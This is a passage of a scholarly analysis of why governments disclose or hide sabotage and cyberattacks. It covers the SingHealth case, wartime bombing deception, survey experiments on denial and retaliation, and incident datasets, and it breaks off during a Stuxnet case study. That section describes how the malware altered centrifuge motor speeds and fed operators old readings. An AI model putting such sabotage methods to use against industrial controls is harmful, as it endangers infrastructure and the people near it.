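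Singapore was unusually open about withholding the name of an attacker it had identified. Officials had already established where the SingHealth attack came from when they cited operational security in July 2018, according to KrASIA's *Hackers target S'pore's PM Lee in SingHealth attack*. In January 2019 the communications minister, S. Iswaran, told parliament that "we know the identity of the attacker" but that he would not comment further for national security reasons. According to the text of his speech, MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019), the attacker's identity appears only in the classified version of the inquiry's report.

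Iswaran's statement warned the attacker that Singapore had identified it, without showing how. Complete silence would have left the attacker less certain. Libicki argues that an attacker hoping to escape punishment has to guess how confident the victim is about who did it, and how confident the victim needs to be before responding. He also argues that states cannot rely on anonymity for a sustained campaign if each attack carries its own risk of identification. If that risk were 10 per cent and independent each time, the chance of remaining unidentified after ten attacks would be about 35 per cent. An attacker who hears nothing may continue a campaign that investigators have already traced, which gives the target more evidence but also subjects it to more attacks.

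### Denying the attacker a damage assessment

Saboteurs often cannot see what they have achieved, and the target's announcements may be their best source of information. The clearest evidence that governments try to withhold such information comes from bombardment in the Second World War. The countries involved were already openly at war, so a wish to avoid escalation cannot explain their secrecy.

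In June 1944 Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London. Most fell two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square, and the Germans relied mainly on reports from Britain to correct their aim. MI5's double agents exaggerated the number landing north and west of the centre and said as little as possible about those in the south and east. This suggested that the bombs were flying too far and that the Germans should shorten their range.

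The V-2 rockets, which followed in September, required a different method, because the Germans could calculate when each one landed. The agents reported real explosions in central London but gave the times of rockets that had come down five to eight miles short. The Germans would match the times and conclude that the short rockets had hit the centre. In the four weeks to 17 February 1945 the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week and ended outside the London region. A captured German map showed that point near Charing Cross.

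Accurate public information threatened the scheme. Masterman says London's evening papers caused great danger by printing maps of where bombs had fallen in various boroughs. The agents also had to truthfully report any hit on a landmark such as St Paul's, since the Germans would soon hear of it from someone else.

On 4 January 1945 the U.S. Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention the balloon bombs that Japan was launching across the Pacific. The aim was to avoid panic and to deny Japan any information about the bombs' results, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Balloon Bombs*. The Nuclear Museum writes that about 285 incidents were reported but the Japanese heard of only one, through a Chinese newspaper. Japan stopped the launches in April, discouraged by their apparent failure.

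In May a balloon bomb killed six picnickers in Oregon, and the government quickly publicised the danger. The Navy and War Departments reasoned that saving "even one American life" outweighed anything the enemy might gain, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Japan's Rambling Balloon Barrage*.

An attacker's response to silence is harder to predict. Japan concluded that its balloons had failed and gave up, but a saboteur who hears nothing after planting a bomb may decide that the fuse was faulty and send a larger bomb. The response depends partly on the attacker's aim. News of success encourages an attacker that wants to cause as much damage as possible over a long campaign. But an attacker that wants to destroy one power plant has less reason to return if it believes the plant is already in ruins, which is what MI5 wanted the Germans to believe about de Havilland. A state whose enemy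 is trying to disable a single facility might therefore do better to exaggerate the damage than to hide it, if it can also fool the enemy's satellites.

### Whether a security reason expires

Officials can cite an investigation to avoid almost any awkward question, and outsiders cannot inspect the secret that supposedly needs protection. But outsiders can ask what would end the need for secrecy, and then see whether the government speaks once that has happened. Officers no longer need to watch an intruder after they arrest or expel him, and technical details become safer to publish after repairs. A damage assessment loses most of its value once the program has replaced what it lost. A government with a genuine reason for secrecy should then be able to announce arrests, publish findings or correct a false account.

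Singapore's handling of a later attack meets this test fairly well. In July 2025 the minister for national security, Shanmugam (2025), said in *CSA’s 10th Anniversary Dinner* that a hacking group known as UNC3886 was then attacking the country's critical infrastructure. He withheld the details but said the government would consider releasing more later. It did so in February 2026, in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026). The hackers had targeted all four major telecommunications companies, used a previously unknown software flaw to get past a firewall and taken a small amount of technical data. The agency said it had withheld these details to preserve operational security. The response had lasted more than eleven months, so it must have been under way for at least four when Shanmugam spoke.

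The agency still named no country, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Singapore Takes Down Chinese Hackers Targeting Telco Networks* links the group to China.

The SingHealth inquiry held 22 days of hearings, mostly in public, and published detailed findings within six months of the attack's announcement. But the government kept the attacker's identity secret, and its stated reason changed from operational security to the broader "national security". Seven years after Iswaran told parliament that the government knew who the attackers were, the digital minister still described them in February 2026 only as likely linked to a foreign government (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Operation CYBER GUARDIAN*).

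Protecting the original investigation is unlikely to explain so long a silence. Officials may be protecting a source who is still in place or, as Baram suggests, trade with China. Both explanations are consistent with officials' statement, reported in the South China Morning Post's *Singapore healthcare cyberattack*, that it was not in the country's interest to catch or even name the perpetrator.

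Source protection is the hardest reason to test because it has no natural end date. An informant or a broken code may remain useful for decades. Masterman's report stayed secret for 27 years, and he defended its publication by arguing that it gave a potential enemy no new useful information. A government's continued silence about how an attack happened is therefore better evidence of source protection than its continued silence about who was responsible. Iran cited "security considerations" in relation to the cause of the July 2020 Natanz fire, so this test applies there.

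The officials who ask for secrecy may also have their own interests in it. Libicki suggests that when two states attack each other covertly, both secret services may try to hide each other's operations, because exposure would shift influence to colleagues who fight openly. An investigation that never reaches a public conclusion can also prolong the uncertainty that gives a government an excuse not to respond.

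Outsiders can apply the test only to attacks that a government has at least partly acknowledged. In the same July 2025 speech, Shanmugam said there were several other attacks, which Singapore had not disclosed for national security reasons.

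## Survey experiments on denial and retaliation

Both Carson's theory and the blame game assume that people demand less retaliation when nobody admits an attack or when they are unsure who carried it out. Historical cases are a poor test of this because leaders choose secrecy when they expect it to work. In a survey experiment, researchers instead randomly assign people to read versions of a fictional news story that differ in one detail, then compare the groups' answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, that detail caused the difference.

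### Denials by the attacker

The most direct test is a set of three experiments on representative samples of Americans in 2022 and 2023. Every participant read that naval vessels had attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf, sinking two. Independent observers said the ships looked Iranian in the Iran experiment (954 people) and Qatari in the Qatar experiment (477 people). Some participants then read that the country's foreign minister had claimed responsibility, and others that he had denied it. Participants rated four possible American responses: public condemnation, economic sanctions, airstrikes, and war with an invasion. The researchers combined the ratings into a scale from 0 to 100.

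Iran's denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points, even though the evidence against Iran was the same in both versions. Support for an airstrike was 22 per cent lower than after an admission, and support for war was 19 per cent lower.

The researchers also asked how sure participants were of Iran's guilt, how much America's reputation would suffer if it did nothing, and how insulted they felt. They estimated that uncertainty accounted for 32 per cent of the denial's effect, reduced concern about reputation for 22 per cent and a weaker sense of insult for 10 per cent. Both kinds of face, reputation for resolve and humiliation, therefore mattered, but less than doubt about who was responsible. This partly answers Reiter's question about why a denial should matter when everyone knows the truth, because some people did not know it or did not believe it.

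The percentages are less reliable than the 14-point effect because the researchers could randomly assign the denial but not feelings of doubt or insult. Participants also chose their preferred response before answering the questions about those feelings, so someone who had just rejected an airstrike might have claimed to be unsure about Iran to justify that choice.

The effect of Qatar's denial was about 50 per cent larger than that of Iran's, and uncertainty accounted for 60 per cent of it. Americans seem more willing to believe a friendlier country.

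Another experiment, with 492 people, tested whether a denial would still work against much stronger evidence. In the scenario, crews on the tankers and nearby ships identified the attackers as Iranian, the American government released satellite images, and other governments and independent journalists supplied evidence that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack. The denial's effect fell to less than a quarter of its earlier size, under about 3.5 points, and did not meet the statistical standard the researchers had set in advance. The denial still made people less certain and less worried about reputation, but it no longer clearly reduced their sense of insult.

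The effect may have persisted but been too small to detect reliably. If answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 25, an experiment with about 250 people per group can reliably detect only differences of six points or more.

The comparison suggests that, for a sabotaged state that wants to avoid retaliating, publishing proof is riskier than announcing the attack. A government can say it was attacked but keep the evidence secret, which leaves the attacker's denial somewhat plausible. Singapore's refusal to name a country in the SingHealth case had this advantage, whether or not that was the motive.

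### An experiment that found no effect

In *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, Pischedda and Cheon (2023) report a different result. In May 2022 they asked 854 US residents to read a scenario about a major explosion at a NATO base in Poland that was sending weapons to Ukraine. In every version, President Putin had earlier warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the weapons kept coming, and intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was probably responsible but could not rule out an accident. Russia claimed responsibility in some versions and denied it in others.

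Russia's denial of responsibility had no statistically significant effect on support for an airstrike on a Russian base in Ukraine or for war against Russian forces there, but it made people less willing to meet Russia's demand to stop the supply of weapons. Pischedda and Cheon conclude that an attacker who denies responsibility loses coercive power without lowering the risk of escalation.

Russia's strength may be one reason for the different results. Most people may reject war with a nuclear power whether or not it admits an attack, so a denial could do little to lower support further. The researchers who ran the tanker experiments expected their effect to shrink against a stronger opponent for this reason. Putin's earlier warning may also have made Russia's denial hard to believe, because it gave a motive and was close to a confession in advance. The date could matter too, because Russia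 had invaded Ukraine only three months earlier and many Americans had already made up their minds about Russia.

Other differences in design explain less. Pischedda and Cheon asked only about military responses, while the tanker experiments also covered condemnation and sanctions. But in the Iran experiment, the denial reduced support for airstrikes and war by a larger percentage than it reduced support for the milder options. The possibility of an accident should have made Russia's denial more effective, because a claim of responsibility would have ruled out an accident and a denial did not.

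Pischedda and Cheon's result therefore limits the claim that denials calm people but does not refute it. A denial probably helps most when the attacker is weak enough for retaliation to be tempting and the evidence leaves some doubt. Many acts of sabotage do leave some doubt, but the targets are often weaker than the attackers, unlike the United States in the tanker story.

Uncertainty about who is responsible for an attack does not always stop the public from wanting to retaliate. Pischedda and Cheon cite the American battleship *Maine*, which sank at Havana in 1898. It was unclear whether Spain was responsible, but "Remember the Maine, to Hell with Spain!" became a rallying cry for war. If a government announces an unexplained explosion, its citizens may decide for themselves who caused it.

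Foreign audiences can also judge an incident differently from domestic ones. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller address the puzzle that a target often knows who carried out an unclaimed attack while other countries still regard the attacker's role as deniable. A target that needs foreign support may therefore hesitate to make an accusation that would persuade only its own people.

### Certainty, timing and the size of the attack

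A target can decide how certain to sound and when to speak, though it cannot control what the attacker says. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied certainty and timing in an experiment on public support for retaliation, along with whether the attack was digital or physical and how much harm it did. Uncertain attribution and long delays before discovery reduced support. Physical attacks that were similarly hard to detect and trace also produced less support than open ones. Together, certainty and timing mattered more than any other feature of the attack.

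The amount of harm had no detectable effect on support for retaliation, which was high even after small attacks. If that holds generally, a government can do little to calm the public by downplaying the damage, and more by expressing doubt about who was responsible. However, Hedgecock and Sukin cite earlier experiments in which people supported retaliation for cyberattacks that caused casualties but preferred restraint after interference in elections. Downplaying an attack may therefore do little to reduce support for retaliation unless it hides deaths.

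The finding on timing is also easy to misapply. In the experiment, a delay meant that the government took a long time to discover the attack. People may react very differently to a government that discovered an attack at once and kept it quiet for months.

*Cyberattacks and public opinion* describes a more detailed test of certainty, in which 2,025 Americans chose between pairs of scenarios. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence sources might be 70 per cent sure that China was behind one attack and 40 per cent sure that Britain was behind another. The scenarios also differed in the proposed retaliation and the risk of escalation. Participants said whether they would retaliate and against whom.

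Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but the effect depended on the suspect and on the participant's party. People gave the benefit of the doubt to allies more often than to rivals. The researchers describe a threshold of certainty that people require before supporting a response. It resembles the threshold v* in the blame game, except that v* concerns whether the attacker is vulnerable to blame, not whether the government has identified the right country. Expressing doubt will therefore give a government less freedom to hold back when everyone already suspects a hated rival, as is usual after sabotage of a nuclear program.

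Officers and officials who know about an attack may react differently from the public. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets read about an attack on American forces in Somalia that caused four military and eight civilian casualties. Depending on the version, the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no named sponsor carried out the attack, using either armed force or a cyberattack. Each cadet then chose a response, ranging from doing nothing to physically attacking a state.

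Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it moved from cyber to physical force, or from insurgents to the state behind them. By that measure, 40.7 per cent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack, compared with 5.0 per cent after an armed one. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, because a cadet responding to an armed attack by the Iranian army had no more severe option. But the pattern also appears where cadets could escalate. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54 per cent escalated, compared with 43 per cent expected from random choices. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 per cent escalated, compared with an expected 29 per cent.

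The cadets nevertheless favoured limited responses to deniable attacks. When the Iranian army had carried out the attack, 27 per cent wanted a physical strike on Iran. Only 7 per cent did when the attackers were Iranian-sponsored insurgents, although 71 per cent of the cadets given that scenario thought Iran's ties to the insurgents were strong. Many said they wanted to deter another attack without starting a larger war.

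In this study, the type of attacker and weapon made the attack deniable, and nobody in the scenario issued a denial. The study therefore cannot show whether silence restrains officers, but it suggests that a leader who hides sabotage from the public may still face calls from inside the government for a reprisal, though probably a limited one.

### How far public opinion binds autocrats

Concealment can protect a leader from public pressure only if that pressure threatens the leader. In autocracies, researchers have studied this question mainly through audience costs, the punishment leaders suffer at home for making a public threat and then backing down. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that scholars had underestimated the ability of non-democracies to generate these costs. In her account, people at home must dislike backing down and be able to punish the leader, and foreigners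 must be able to see this.

Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015 to test whether the public disapproves when its government backs down. Of these, 3,261 read about one country invading another. In one version the Chinese government stayed out, and in others it made a threat or sent forces and then backed down. Disapproval was 12 percentage points higher when the government made a verbal threat and backed down than when it stayed out. The difference was 5.6 points in the first round of the survey and 14 in the second, so its exact size is uncertain. Participants objected mainly because they thought an empty threat would damage China's international reputation.

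Fear does not seem to have stopped participants from criticising the government, since 40.7 per cent disapproved of what it had done in their version of the story. Many also said they would express disapproval through social media, the press or the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Li and Chen suspect that leaders take online anger seriously because it can lead to street protests. But expressing disapproval in a survey takes little effort, and it does not show that leaders would change their policy. The sample was also younger, better educated and more urban than China as a whole.

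In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe describe two further experiments they ran in China, on territorial and maritime disputes. They too found that citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force. But citizens approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government does not carry out. Approval also rose when official propaganda linked present restraint to future success.

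A Chinese leader who wants to avoid a fight has other ways to calm the public. For *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Johnston asked Chinese citizens in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Their results suggest that leaders could make concessions easier by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, invoking China's peaceful identity, accepting United Nations mediation or stressing the economic costs of war. American military threats could have the opposite effect and make the public more hostile.

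These findings weaken fear of the public as an explanation for Chinese silence about sabotage. Respondents in the experiments punished the government for failing to carry out an explicit threat, and a government can disclose an attack without threatening anyone. It can denounce the attacker in vague terms, promise that China will grow stronger and do nothing more. Silence is safer if leaders doubt that this would satisfy the public, for example because the damage was humiliating or the attacker was the United States. In a separate analysis of five surveys, Weiss found Chinese attitudes more hawkish than dovish, which gives leaders some reason for doubt.

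Evidence from actual crises suggests that publicity matters. *How Crisis Visibility Conditions Public Opinion Influence on Foreign Policy* compares several Chinese crises, including Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, using posts from the social network Weibo. In highly visible crises, nationalist anger grew most and the government escalated its response. It held back in the one crisis that attracted little attention. Carson's theory predicts this pattern, but the Chinese government strongly influences what becomes visible, and it may have restricted coverage because it had already decided on restraint.

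Leaders may also want the public to be angry. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that vivid displays of public hostility draw foreign attention to a government's threats, while the government's visible efforts to manage the anger assure foreigners that the threats are conditional. According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Beijing often tells foreign governments that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise. A government that uses public anger this way might publicise sabotage to strengthen its bargaining position.

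Public opinion therefore seems to constrain Chinese leaders somewhat, mostly after they have made a specific threat in a publicly visible crisis. The results may not apply to Iran, Syria or Russia. Li and Chen chose China partly because scholars expect audience costs to be more likely in single-party states than in other autocracies, and they caution that their findings may not generalise.

### The missing experiment

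In all these experiments, participants know about the attack or crisis from the start. The researchers vary what the attacker says, how sure the target is, what kind of attack took place or what the government threatens, but not whether the target's own government hides the attack. Results about an attacker's denial may not carry over to a target's false story, which brings the added risk of exposure.

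After hackers used software from the company SolarWinds to enter American government networks, a poll found that only 48 per cent of respondents had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about the hack. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* suggests that this low awareness may have contributed to Americans' reluctance to escalate. The poll is weak evidence of how people react when they hear little about an attack, because those who follow such news may differ from those who don't, and the hack was already public.

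No study published by late 2026 appears to have directly tested concealment by the target. Sukin and Hedgecock's experiment, one of the newest, varies only the attacker and the weapon.

A suitable experiment could have participants read about a fire at a missile plant. In different versions, the government would blame faulty wiring, blame an unknown saboteur, or name a rival state. The attacker would stay silent in every version. Participants would rate the government and say how strongly they supported retaliation. Some of those who had read about faulty wiring would then see a leaked document showing that the fire was sabotage. In one version of the leak, officials had known from the first day, and in another they had learned only that week. The difference in the government's ratings between these two versions would measure the penalty for lying, separately from any anger at the attack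 or at the late news.

Testing full concealment requires a different design, because people cannot react to a fire they have never heard of. One group would read only the leaked document, and another would read nothing about the plant and rate the government.

The results would show how likely exposure must be before honesty is the better policy. Suppose that disclosing the attack costs the government D points of approval, a false story that holds costs S, and a false story that collapses costs X. S may be above zero because people blame the government for a careless accident. If the probability of exposure is p, the false story costs pX + (1 − p)S on average. When X is greater than S, it costs less than disclosure as long as p is below

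p* = (D − S)/(X − S).

If D is 10, S is 2 and X is 25, lying is better for the government only when the chance of exposure is below about 35 per cent. If X is only 12, the figure rises to 80 per cent. The advantage of concealment therefore depends heavily on the penalty for exposure, which nobody seems to have measured for sabotage. The calculation covers only approval. Measuring participants' support for retaliation would show whether exposure also revives the pressure for war that the government had tried to avoid.

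Researchers would need about 800 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 3.5 points, assuming the same spread of answers as before. That difference is roughly the upper limit of the denial's effect when the evidence against Iran was strong. They would also need participants outside the United States, since Americans have little experience of a foreign power repeatedly sabotaging their weapons programs.

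## Counts of attacks that governments disclosed or hid

Survey experiments show how people react once they know about an attack, but not how often governments disclose attacks. To measure that, researchers have collected records of real attacks and noted what each government said about them. The largest collections cover cyberattacks, which security companies, journalists and officials often report.

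### Baram's count

Baram's study *Public Secrets* comes closest to a direct count of disclosure. She catalogued state cyber operations from 1996 to 2019 and classified how attackers and defenders handled publicity, using a range of strategies instead of a yes or no. About 50 per cent of defenders used a public strategy, compared with 20 per cent of perpetrators. Democracies tended to claim credit for their own attacks and name their attackers, while less democratic states tended towards public denial.

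A public strategy can be a denial as well as an admission. If the 50 per cent includes defenders who publicly denied an attack, fewer than half admitted one. The 20 per cent also includes more than confessions. Brown and Fazal (2021), in *#SorryNotSorry*, found that accused states typically neither confirm nor deny responsibility. They decline to comment or issue a "non-denial denial", which keeps a crisis stable without ruling out that they were responsible.

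Baram's summary of her results omits the number of cases, which makes the percentages harder to judge. Reclassifying four attacks would move a percentage by ten points in a set of 40, but by one point in a set of 400.

Baram had earlier worked on the same question with the political scientist Udi Sommer. Their 2019 conference paper examined why, and in what geopolitical circumstances, victims give up the advantages of anonymity, according to CCDCOE's *11th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2019). In a commentary published that September, they listed several motives for going public. A victim may want to shame the attacker for breaking international norms, or to show that it has the technical skill to trace an attack and perhaps to answer it. It may also expect the attacker or a third party to reveal the attack, and prefer to speak first. Baram and Sommer planned to collect their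 own data on cyber conflict between states to measure how much each motive influences a government's choice.

Some of the governments counted in the 50 per cent may have disclosed an attack only because they thought it would come out anyway, and they might have hidden a similar attack at a closed site.

### Who names the attacker

Researchers at Heidelberg University built another dataset, HD-CY.CON, which covers 1,265 cyber incidents from 2000 to 2019. It separates political attribution, usually by a government, from technical attribution, usually by a security company that has examined the attacker's methods. In *Security through Obfuscation*, Harnisch and Zettl-Schabath used the dataset to compare regimes and found that autocracies use proxies to disguise their attacks on democracies. They also found that democracies benefit from security companies that can identify an attacker without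 creating political pressure to escalate. In Carson's terms, the public learns from the company's report who attacked, but the report does not commit the government to act.

HD-CY.CON became the basis of the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC). EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, drawn from more than 220 public sources and 600 Twitter accounts. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* counts every statement by anyone since 2022 that assigns responsibility for an incident. Most come from democracies, and most of those are technical reports. Official government statements are much less common. Actors in autocracies often claim responsibility for attacks, especially Russian criminals and patriotic hackers who boast of their work.

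Baram and EuRepoC both find that attribution comes mainly from democracies, but they measure different things. Baram classified the behaviour of states, while EuRepoC counts statements by anyone and assigns them to the speaker's country. Slovakia, for example, has the largest share of attributions in the European Union because a large security company has its headquarters there, so its share is weak evidence of how the Slovak government responds to attacks.

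Official accusations also vary in detail. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, found that some identified individuals working for a particular state's agencies, while others named only a hacking group. The number of accusations counted against Russia therefore depends on whether a researcher includes those that name only a group widely associated with Russia.

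### Figures for 2025

EuRepoC recorded 211 cyber operations in the European Union in 2024 and 179 in 2025, although the number of targets affected rose from 357 to 388. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) reports that most incidents remain unattributed. Ransomware is an exception because the criminals usually identify themselves to collect the money. Known groups had been publicly linked to 23 of the 41 ransomware attacks.

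In the tracker, by contrast, the vast majority of incidents eventually receive an attribution. Both can be true if many attributions come late. Most come within four months of an incident's start, but some take more than 50 months, and official and legal attributions tend to be slower than leaks or boasts. A count made in February 2026 would therefore show many of the previous year's incidents as unattributed.

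Several governments took months to make an accusation. Germany waited until 2025 to blame a Russian state-sponsored group for breaking into its air traffic control company in August 2024, although the press had pointed to Russia soon after the breach. In April 2025, hackers opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam for several hours, and the head of Norway's security police publicly blamed pro-Russian hackers in August. Poland moved faster, with its prime minister telling government leaders on 14 January 2026 about a 29 December attack on the energy network. Because the attack had failed, describing it also advertised the country's defences.

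Short-term trends in these datasets need careful interpretation. Rottinger, Hemmelskamp and Zettl-Schabath (2026), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, count 207 operations added in the last quarter of 2025, above the long-term average of 186, but some of those operations began in earlier quarters. In January 2025, the University of Maryland changed how it finds incidents for its database. Its *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026) marks which method produced each record, so that researchers do not mistake the effects of the new method for a real change in incidents.

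These figures count the incidents that became public and record who assigned blame. They do not measure what share of victims chose to disclose, so none of them extends Baram's 50 per cent beyond 2019.

### The attacks that never enter the count

Datasets overstate how often governments disclose attacks, because they can include only attacks that somebody has made public. Suppose that governments detect 200 attacks and announce 40. Another 40 leak through security companies or officials, and the remaining 120 never become public. A researcher who finds every public case will count 80 attacks and report that governments disclosed 50 per cent of them. The true rate is 40 out of 200, or 20 per cent.

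The error depends on how many of the hidden attacks leak. Let d be the true share that targets disclose, and r the share of undisclosed attacks that become public anyway. The dataset will then show a disclosure rate of

d / (d + (1 − d)r).

In the example, d is 0.2 and r is 40/160, or 0.25, which gives 0.5. The next table works backwards from a dataset with 50 per cent disclosure, roughly the rate in Baram's.

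| Share of hidden attacks that leak | True disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 9% |

If researchers find every announcement, the true rate is therefore at most 50 per cent, and it could be far lower. Researchers cannot calculate r from the data, because the attacks they would need to count are missing from it.

Attacks that the target never noticed distort the count in a different way. If security companies later uncover ten such attacks in the example, the dataset grows to 90 cases and the apparent disclosure rate falls to 44 per cent, although the targets are no more secretive than before.

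Some attackers aim to go unnoticed. In *What's the Real Cybersecurity Risk?*, Farrell (2013) quotes an architect of Stuxnet who compared the most elegant attacks to bank frauds that "work best when the victim doesn't even know he's been robbed". Farrell concludes that many of the most interesting attacks may never become public.

Unreported attacks are also unlikely to resemble the known ones. In *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, Oppenheimer (2024) measured how long it took the press to first report attacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The delay depended on whether the attacker was a state and on what the attack did. He argues that the attacks still unreported probably share features with those that took longest to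 surface. They are least likely to be the work of non-state groups or to simply knock a system offline, which users notice at once. This leaves mainly state operations that steal information or quietly alter it. Fast16, which falsified the results of explosives simulations, is of this kind and took about two decades to become public.

Commercial incentives also limit which attacks become public. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) point out in *A tale of two cybers* that security companies look at only some threats and publish reports on only some of those. These companies favour sophisticated attacks on prominent victims and neglect civil society groups that cannot pay for protection. A nuclear laboratory is a prominent victim, but this preference does little to expose attacks on it if it never lets an outside company examine its machines.

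### What comparisons can still show

Even if the overall disclosure rate in the dataset is wrong, comparisons between groups of states can be sound. If hidden attacks leak at the same rate in two groups, the group with the higher disclosure rate in the dataset also has the higher true rate, but leak rates probably vary.

Hidden attacks enter a dataset only if they leak, so governments that leak less can look more open. Suppose democracies and autocracies each detect 200 attacks and announce 40. Half of the democracies' 160 hidden attacks leak, because they have a free press and inquisitive legislators, but only an eighth of the autocracies' do. The dataset will then contain 120 attacks on democracies, a third of them announced, and 60 on autocracies, two-thirds of them announced. The autocracies will look twice as open, although both groups announced the same share of the attacks they detected.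 So if a dataset shows democracies disclosing more often, the true gap is probably wider than it looks.

It is less certain that democracies leak more in this field. The research on terrorism that Reiter cited suggests that autocracies hide attacks well, but news of an attack on an autocracy can also leak from the democracy that carried it out. For example, one of Stuxnet's architects spoke to an American reporter.

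Baram's finding about regimes should be more reliable than the 50 per cent figure, because it mostly concerns what governments said in public, which is easier to observe than silence. Even so, democracies and autocracies may face different kinds of attack, and a government may find it easier to accuse an enemy it already sanctions than one it trades with.

Comparing disclosure rates over time raises a similar problem. As more companies and journalists look for intrusions, more of the attacks that governments hid become public, and the dataset counts them as cases of silence. This lowers the apparent rate of disclosure even if governments have not changed. A rise in the apparent rate over the same period would therefore be good evidence that governments had become more open, though perhaps only because they expected to be found out.

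Data for recent years have the opposite bias, because hidden attacks have had less time to leak. In the first example, if only 10 of the 160 hidden attacks had leaked after a year, the dataset would show 80 per cent disclosure. That figure would fall to 50 per cent once another 30 leaked.

### From stolen files to wrecked machines

The Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* contains the best-known count of cyber operations between rival states. It lists 272 major operations from 2000 to 2016, of which 148 were espionage, 89 were disruption and 35 were degradation, the category nearest to sabotage. Because degradation is such a small share, the overall disclosure rate can be very different from the rate for sabotage. If victims had disclosed only five of the 35 degradation operations but 55 per cent of the rest, the overall rate would still have been about 50 per cent.

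The Cato analysis took the small number of destructive attacks as a sign that states show restraint in cyberspace. Oppenheimer doubts that researchers have measured restraint accurately, because the record leaves out the attacks that are hardest to see.

Outsiders are also more likely to discover spying than sabotage. A group that steals information may use similar tools against many victims, and any victim can call in a security company that then publishes its findings. Bendiek and colleagues report that the most active criminal and state-linked groups in the EU targeted an average of 12.2 countries each, and the North Korean group Lazarus targeted 31. Outsiders have far fewer chances to find malware written for the machinery of one enrichment plant.

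Governments have a particular reason to disclose thefts of personal data, because the people affected may need to protect themselves. Baram and Sommer think this was one reason Singapore disclosed the SingHealth attack, since the thief might have used the records to obtain more information about citizens. People have no similar need to know about a broken centrifuge unless the damage endangers those nearby.

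When sabotage causes a fire or an explosion, outsiders may see the damage immediately, and the government has to explain it. If the government blames faulty wiring and people believe that explanation, the event does not enter a cyber dataset, even if malware caused it. These datasets therefore undercount partial concealment, the strategy that matters most at a damaged site. They also exclude bomb and drone attacks by design.

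EuRepoC (2025) found no steady increase in the rate of political responses as operations became more intense, so researchers cannot assume that governments speak up more as the damage gets worse.

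## Iran's response to Stuxnet, 2010–2011

Outsiders learned more about Stuxnet than they usually do about sabotage at a closed nuclear site, because international inspectors had cameras at the doors of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and the malware spread to more than 100,000 other computers, where security companies could study it. Researchers can therefore compare what Iranian officials said in 2010 and 2011 with what was happening to their machines. The attackers' identity is also fairly clear. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet in an operation code-named Olympic Games, and Fidler (2012), a law professor, wrote that this settled the question.

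### What Stuxnet did

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas very fast to separate out the lighter atoms that reactors and bombs need. At Natanz, 164 IR-1 centrifuges formed a cascade, and 18 cascades formed a module. Siemens controllers operated the frequency converters that set the speed of the centrifuges' motors. Stuxnet took over those controllers. They had no internet connection, so it probably arrived on a removable drive that an employee had used on an infected computer.

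Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reconstruct the attack from Symantec's analysis of the code. The IR-1's motor has a nominal frequency of 1,064 hertz, though Iran often ran it at 1,007 to reduce breakages. Stuxnet instructed the motors to speed up to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, close to the frequency at which the aluminium rotor breaks apart. It then restored normal operation and waited 27 days before slowing the motors towards 2 hertz for 50 minutes. After another 27 days, the cycle began again.

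The motors probably never reached 1,410 hertz. The converters raised the frequency by about 0.35 hertz per second, so after 15 minutes the motors would have reached between 1,324 and 1,381 hertz, depending on where they started. But that increase may have been enough to take them past a resonant frequency at which the rotor breaks.

An earlier version of Stuxnet, active by late 2007, closed valves in six of a module's 18 cascades. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* explains that this was meant to damage the rotors through excess pressure. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), attacking only some of the cascades could have broken many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

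Stuxnet switched off the converters' warnings and sent the control room readings from weeks earlier, so the plant seemed to operators to be running normally. According to Aanonsen's *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025), managers blamed the damage on human error. About 10 per cent of IR-1 centrifuges broke each year even without interference, so a run of failures did not in itself suggest an attack.

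### What inspectors saw and what Iran said

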